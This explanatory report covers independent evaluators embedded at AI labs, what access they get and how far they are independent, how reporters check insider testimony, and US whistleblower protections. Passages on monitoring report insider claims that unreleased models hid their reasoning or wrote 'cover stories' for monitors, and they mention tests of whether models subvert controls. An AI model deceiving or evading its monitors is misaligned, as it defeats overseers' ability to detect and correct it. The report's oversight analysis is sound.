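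- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
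- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

Goodfire's role resembles consulting more than auditing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but a financial auditor in merger talks with its client would have to step aside.

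Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides every request for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

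Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because other outsiders cannot test those models. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its monitors, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, whose role is therefore a little like that of the independent directors who oversee a company's audit. But OpenAI still approves the staff and controls access.

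### When an employee's statement needs the company's signature

Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week of training, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for the gap in the monitoring records it can see. If OpenAI declined and the records were unavailable, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

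The rule has some merit. An engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a signed statement commits the company, unlike an informal conversation. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its own account. If the company refuses a request, it is hard to tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

Financial auditors also use signed statements. Managers must give the auditor a letter confirming, among other things, that they have handed over all the relevant records. If they refuse to sign, the auditor normally cannot give a clean opinion, whereas the immediate consequence for OpenAI of refusing is an unfavourable passage in Apollo's report.

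Access to employees is also limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter employees with complaints. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

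### The terms side by side

| | METR's October review of Anthropic's report | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | Audit of a listed US company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section of a risk report | Internal tools, data and staff; the November study covered AI's effect on research speed | Apollo: whether models subvert controls. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests | The company's accounts |
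| Duration | Came out nearly ten weeks after the report | Ongoing access; the November study took eleven weeks | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks | Every year |
| Choice of questions | Followed Anthropic's claims | METR makes its own risk assessments | Agreed with OpenAI in advance | The regulator's standards and the auditor |
| Redaction | Anthropic could veto the whole review | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that they matter | OpenAI can request redactions; assessors can disclose that they matter | Evidence stays private, but managers cannot edit the opinion |
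| Delay | The veto covered this too | The November study came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request a delay | The law sets filing deadlines |
| Payment | None | None, but free use of models | Transluce: none, but OpenAI covers computing costs | The company pays, through independent directors |
| Who can end access | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company can replace the auditor, but must disclose this and hire another |

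OpenAI has a reasonable argument for some delay in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers generally accept such delays for flaws that an attacker could use. The argument is much weaker when assessors find that a lab's claim was false, because publishing that finding doesn't help attackers.

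### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend on how far the auditor relies on the company's word and how much of the company the audit covers.

- **AAL-1** was the best practice in AI when they wrote. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about particular systems.
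- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.
- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the result. It is not feasible yet either.

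The scale is older than the new arrangements, so placing them on it takes judgement. Transluce's pilot probably belongs at AAL-1, because it is a short review of one part of OpenAI's work using material that OpenAI selects. METR's November study at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had internal data and interviewed staff, but it examined one source of risk and depended on Anthropic for most of the data. Someone who cared more about depth of access than breadth might place it at AAL-2.

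A level describes an audit at a single point in time. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For example, a conclusion about a monitoring system would lapse if the lab replaced the monitor.

They also want standard contracts, so that a lab cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" would work like the regulator created after the Enron scandal. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the subject well but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

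### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and makes four objections, some stronger than others.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would have to withdraw. US rules on auditors' independence cover spouses and live-in partners but not ordinary friendships, so whether Gyges is right depends on relationships that METR's general disclosure does not specify. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would be a sensible way to settle the question.

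METR's record does not establish whether it has been too lenient with Anthropic. It agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings five times, but the risk may have been low each time. It also published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which one would not expect from an assessor trying to please a company it was friendly with.

Gyges also objects to METR's size. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November study took roughly 27 person-weeks. A team that small can't watch a whole company, but it can find specific faults. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also worked for three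 weeks.

In 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, and they still failed to stop trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion. A larger team with legal powers is better placed than METR to find problems, but it can still miss a great deal if it is examining other parts of the business.

The objection about money is weaker. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept free use of the labs' models, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. METR needs this access to do its work, as a financial auditor needs a client's records, although a lab could withdraw the access.

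Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the research institute RAND Corporation, which got the money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If that total includes the $10 million, the grant is about 14% of it, which is significant but probably not enough to make METR dependent on one donor.

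Payment is a greater concern with another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which it chose in September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source existed yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its size matters less than how far the staff who write the evaluations depend on keeping this client. Arthur Andersen, which belonged to the same organisation as Accenture until 2000, was also large enough to survive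 without Enron, whose accounts it audited.

METR's lack of authority is probably the most important objection, though Gyges ranks it last. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find another. METR's protection is mainly reputational, since Anthropic would have to explain why it had removed an evaluator it had publicly praised. That might be enough in ordinary times, but it is much less likely to be enough if METR is about to publish something that could halt a release. Bills before Congress would put government evaluators inside the labs instead.

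### The labs' reasons for keeping control

OpenAI has faced a more specific complaint, that it promised more access than it delivered. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked.

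Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion but welcomes the programme, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

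OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Standards are indeed lacking, which is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but this does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access.

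Both labs also argue that some of the information is dangerous to release. Anthropic says it withholds some evidence from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It described the redactions in METR's November study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is partly a safety argument, because faster competitors could make the whole field more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose was behind a particular redaction. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk.

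Leaks are a realistic concern. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor embedded at several labs would be an attractive target, so labs have good reason to insist that assessors work on site and use the lab's devices. Those precautions protect the evidence during the assessment, but they do not require the lab to decide which parts of the finished report the public may read. A body that both sides trusted could decide that instead.

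## Testimony and documents from insiders

In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received 4,000 pages of internal papers belonging to Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette company. The sender used the pseudonym "Mr. Butts". Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the company, had secretly copied the papers. Less than a month before the papers arrived, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that cigarettes were not addictive.

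*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) explains that Glantz and his colleagues studied the papers alongside others from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco, a company in the same group. They submitted five articles to the medical journal JAMA, which sent them to eight reviewers instead of the usual three and published them all in July 1995. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covers the two companies' research and internal comments on nicotine from 1962 to 1984. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), another of the five, describes how lawyers helped choose which scientific projects the industry paid for.

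Brown & Williamson itself settled whether the papers were genuine. In February 1995 its lawyer inspected them at the university library, said they had been stolen from the company and demanded them back. After that, the company couldn't easily call them forgeries. "That resolved any questions we had about the authenticity of the materials," Glantz said, as Weiner (1996) recounts in *The Cigarette Papers*. The company sued for their return, but California's Supreme Court refused to suppress them, and the library put them online.

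### What Jeffrey Wigand added

The papers showed what company staff had known decades earlier but revealed much less about what executives knew in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand could speak about that because he had been Brown & Williamson's head of research from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993.

Wigand told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 1995 that the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had lied to Congress about nicotine. He also said that company lawyers had altered the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that the company had kept using an additive after he warned that it might cause cancer. CBS held the interview back for fear of a lawsuit over Wigand's confidentiality agreement. That November he testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, with tobacco lawyers present. The *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS then broadcast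 the interview.

Nobody could authenticate Wigand's memories the way Brown & Williamson had authenticated the papers. His job showed he had been in a position to know, and the oath exposed him to prosecution if he lied. Investigators could also compare some of what he knew with outside records. In 1994 he secretly advised the US Food and Drug Administration while it investigated whether Brown & Williamson used a tobacco plant bred for extra nicotine. The agency found invoices for more than half a million pounds of that tobacco shipped to the company.

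No such documents supported Wigand's account of Sandefur's private remarks, and Sandefur denied it. Federal prosecutors later investigated the executives' statements to Congress but never charged them with perjury. Brown & Williamson gave reporters a 500-page dossier on Wigand's character. The *Journal* checked it and found little support for many of the serious accusations.

### What insiders at AI labs have reported

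Insiders at AI labs have described things they witnessed, leaked a few documents and given many opinions about risk. The firsthand accounts and documents may show whether a lab did what it claimed, but even a well-informed opinion about risk can't, because it concerns what might happen rather than what the lab did.

| Date | What insiders reported | Claim it bears on | What they mainly offered |
|---|---|---|---|
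| May 2024 | OpenAI gave a safety team far less computing power than it had promised | OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing power to the problem | Witnessed facts |
| June 2024 | Labs keep important safety information to themselves | Staff can raise concerns safely | Opinion |
| July 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week | OpenAI tests its models properly before release | Witnessed facts |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gave testers days where they once had months | The same | Witnessed facts |
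| September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing towards a catastrophe | Labs put safety first | Opinion |
| October 2026 | OpenAI does not take enough care | OpenAI's safeguards keep pace with its models | Opinion, with some facts |
| November 2026 | Unreleased models may be impossible to control | Labs can use such models safely | Opinion, with some facts |

Reports about OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o show how fact and opinion can become mixed. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date. One insider said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team confirmed that the tests took a week and called the schedule squeezed, but said this was enough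 time to finish them.

A critic and a defender of the company gave the same figure for the length of the tests, so it is well established. They disagreed about whether a week was enough, which the figure alone cannot settle. Testimony from April 2025 is more useful on that question. Someone who had tested the older GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers just days. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

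In June 2024, 13 current and former lab staff, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. The signatories wrote that labs know a great deal about their models' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They asked the labs not to punish people who speak out. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter described no particular incident, so investigators could not use it to confirm or refute any lab's account of its testing, and its main value to them was the list of names.

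### The warnings of 2026

Researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left within days of each other in February 2026, as Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic with a post that reached more than 100 million people. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt "locked in a race to get there first".

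*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of the researcher's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

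Hubinger's and Marks's statements are good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, since employees seldom gain by publicly agreeing with someone who has just quit in protest. The 10% is still a personal estimate, but Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is closer to a fact about the company, and it bears directly on any claim that Anthropic knows how to make its future models safe. Neither company responded immediately and Coxon did not answer questions from the Associated Press, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), so nobody could press him for particular decisions or dates.

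David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, had led transparency work on its safety team. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and was not taking the care its technology now required. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

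The essay also contained facts that someone could check. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay from 华尔街见闻, reports that Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. Robinson described a failure after the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards. An alarm went off during a training run but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. An assessor could not settle from OpenAI's logs whether the company takes enough care, but could use them to confirm or correct this account in minutes, since they should show when the alarm went off and when staff stopped the run.

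In November, more than two dozen people told Axios about internal debates over models that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors.

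OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company disputed the staff's fears in its reply.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story about secret work, but we can't tell from that number what share of the two companies' thousands of employees agree. Some of the sources worked outside the companies and may have been repeating what friends told them. The claim about cover stories is the most useful to pursue, because the conduct it describes would have left transcripts. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so if the sources are right, readers may have to wait for another leak or for OpenAI to publish the transcripts.

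### How a reporter checks what an insider provides

A reporter usually begins by asking how the insider knows. An insider who ran a test can describe its length and results, but one who heard about it secondhand can only refer the reporter to someone who was there. Coxon, for example, worked on how to train models, so his account of the training teams should carry more weight than anything he might have heard about the security staff.

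Corroboration is support for a statement from a source that does not depend on the person who made it. Suppose each insider who reports a skipped test has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If three of them separately looked for the results and found none, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them heard it from the third, the chance is still 20%. Reporters therefore ask each source what they saw themselves and who else was present, preferably without revealing what the others have said.

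Reporters check a document's metadata, the information stored with the file about who created it and when. An email saved in its original form often carries a digital signature from the company's mail server, which can show that nobody has changed the text. A screenshot of a chat message has no such signature and is easy to fake. Metadata can also identify the person who leaked the file, so reporters generally remove it before they publish or share a copy.

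Public records can expose simple mistakes. Nolan wrote that Coxon announced his departure on a Monday, while the Associated Press said Tuesday. The timestamp on the post would settle the date. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that nearly half the staff working on long-term safety had left. Readers could check part of this claim because Fortune (2024) named eight of those people, and anyone could look for their announcements or new employers.

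The reporter then gives the company a chance to respond to questions precise enough that an answer could be false. "Did you finish this test before 13 May?" is much harder to evade than "Do you take safety seriously?" The company may correct a date, supply a missing document or confirm by its reaction that the papers are real, as Brown & Williamson did. If it doesn't respond, that proves little, since lawyers often advise silence whether or not a story is true.

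### Checking the 20% promise

OpenAI's promise of computing power is a good case for these steps because it included a number. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

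Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed each team's share every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. The sources said that leaders routinely turned down the team's requests, and they named the executive who delivered the refusals. Members of the team would have witnessed refusals like these.

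Leike partly confirmed the shortage under his own name, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop reported an unnamed team member's claim that the company often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the claim may not be separate support. A disagreement among Kahn's sources is more helpful, because it suggests they weren't repeating an agreed story. Most said the shortage worsened after Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start.

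Nobody published the quarterly budgets, so investigators had no metadata to examine. OpenAI's announcement confirmed the wording of the promise, and a research paper from December 2023 showed that the team had enough chips to run some experiments, but neither document gave the team's share of computing power.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model, but they gave no figure. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research operation.

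A number appeared two years later. The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Whether that broke the promise depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, and offered several possibilities:

| Possible meaning of the promise | Share due in the first year | Would 1–2% be enough? |
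|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | No |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | No |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year | 1–2% | Yes, so far |

The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could argue that it promised the computing power for the problem, not for one team, and that alignment work elsewhere in the company should count. That reading is generous, since OpenAI announced the promise together with the team, but the wording does not rule it out. The evidence strongly supports the sources' statement that Superalignment got far less than 20% while it existed, but it does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company's chip budgets from 2023 onwards and a list of the projects it counts as work on the problem would come much closer to settling that question.

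### Motives and selective leaks

Some of Kahn's sources had just lost their team, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The sources also had reasons to keep quiet, because they feared losing their jobs or shares that OpenAI could take back under its exit agreements. Insiders often have motives for speaking against a company. Williams had sought money from Brown & Williamson before his copies became public, and Wigand had been fired. But Williams's papers were genuine, and so were the invoices for the high-nicotine tobacco. A source's motive is a reason to look harder for corroboration, and it matters most when no corroboration exists.

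Motives can also affect which documents an insider shares. Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were among the OpenAI staff who compiled memos about Altman's conduct. The *New Yorker* described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Some board members found them persuasive. Such a file could mislead even if every item in it were accurate, because someone building a case has little reason to include times when the accused behaved well. A reporter can ask for the messages before and after each quoted one, and ask the company what is missing.

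Employees who warn that a model is too powerful to release can also make their company look good by drawing attention to the model's abilities, and many of them own shares. Financial interest does not explain Coxon's warning well, since he gave up his job, but a reporter should consider it when an anonymous source describes astonishing abilities and provides no transcript.

The number of people who see a decision limits what any of these checks can achieve. Superalignment had about 25 members, enough for Kahn to find several who remembered the refusals. But calculating the team's percentage of the company's computing power also required knowing the company's total, which probably far fewer people knew. If only four people attend the meeting where a lab decides to shorten a test, and one of them talks to a reporter, only three others could confirm it, including whoever made the decision. Approaching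 them may reveal that somebody has talked, and the lab will have only a few people to suspect.

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who, it said, had violated its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, 2026). A lab has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets, and outsiders can't judge the accusation without knowing what the material was. Whatever it was, colleagues who hold evidence about a safety claim now have more reason to think they could lose their jobs for sharing it.

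## Legal protection for insiders and its gaps

Most American employers can fire staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an insider who gives outsiders evidence about an AI lab usually needs the protection of a whistleblower law to keep their job. Most of those laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, but much of what could make a lab dangerous is legal. For example, no federal law stops a lab from shortening a safety test or using a model it cannot reliably monitor. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which lab employees signed in June 2024, gives this gap as the reason ordinary protections are not enough for them.

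According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government agency that a model might escape its test environment. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. Private employees depend mostly on state laws, and nearly all of these, though not New York's, cover only reports of suspected legal violations.

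### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Labs can also pressure people who have already left. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted in Futurism. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the ban covered criticism based on facts that were already public.

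Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later described departures from OpenAI's safety teams, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets.

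Vox broke the story in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that Altman had signed company documents giving OpenAI wide power over former employees' shares. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released past employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

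Press coverage allowed Kokotajlo to keep both his equity and his right to criticise the company. No court had ruled on the agreement, so staff at other labs could not rely on the outcome.

### Reporting a broken law in California

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, where the main protection for whistleblowers is the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2021). It covers employees of almost every private and public employer in the state. They may report anything they have reasonable cause to believe violates a federal or state statute, or a federal, state or local rule, to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's notice to workers, *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, also covers reports of unsafe conditions in the employee's own workplace. Neither document lists the press as a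 permitted recipient.

The remedies are fairly strong. A law firm's guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, lists reinstatement, lost pay, damages for emotional distress, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. Since 2024, courts have also presumed retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, unless the employer proves otherwise.

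But these rules protect only employees who report a suspected violation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. California's presumption would put the burden of proof on OpenAI if she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, but she would have no claim under the law if she thought the launch was legal but reckless.

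The California law generally excludes independent contractors. It also does not restrict action against employees who disclose trade secrets. This could matter a great deal, because evidence about a model's safety often includes details of how the lab trained it.

Federal law partly fills this gap. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter gives individuals immunity from lawsuits and prosecution under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a sealed court filing. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, but it does not cover disclosing secrets to reporters or breaking into files. It also does not protect anyone's job, so a lab may still be able to fire an engineer for showing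 a document to the state attorney general.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

SB 53 (California, 2025) protects some lab employees who report dangers, even if the lab has broken no law. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken SB 53's publication and safety rules. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or another covered employee who can investigate.

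The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a specified kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
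- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, but a danger that might kill 40 people would not qualify. For this reason, Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard of "substantial and specific" danger. They note that courts have not interpreted that standard to require a catastrophe.

SB 53 forbids labs from making contracts that prevent these reports. It uses the same burden of proof as the general California law and adds a faster remedy. A judge who finds reasonable cause to think that a lab has retaliated can issue a temporary order before the case is decided, and must consider whether the lab's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates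 to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law overall but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights.

From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on what covered employees have disclosed. This may give outsiders their first official indication of how often these employees raise concerns, though not of which labs they work for.

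SB 53 indirectly helps engineers who do not work on these risks, even though they are not covered employees. The law makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so any employee can report a suspected breach under California's general whistleblower law. An engineer who learned that a promised safety test never took place might be protected in reporting it, whereas two years earlier the same omission might have been legal.

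### Safety claims made to investors

Securities law applies when a company misleads investors, whatever the subject. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other frauds under federal law or violations of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company who can investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can win reinstatement, back pay with interest and legal costs, but must normally file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days.

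The Act covers Google DeepMind's parent company, which has been listed for years, and has applied to Anthropic since it went public in November 2026. If Anthropic's prospectus had falsely described a safeguard as working, an employee could report it as a possible fraud, provided the safeguard mattered to investors. But if the company had disclosed that the safeguard was weak, the employee would have no fraud to report, however dangerous the weakness.

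The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under section 806, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. Accenture's staff probably qualify when they evaluate Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for the work. METR is less clearly a contractor, because it takes no payment from Anthropic for its risk assessments.

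Section 806 does not cover leaks to the press either. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind California's federal courts, ruled against two Boeing auditors fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper.

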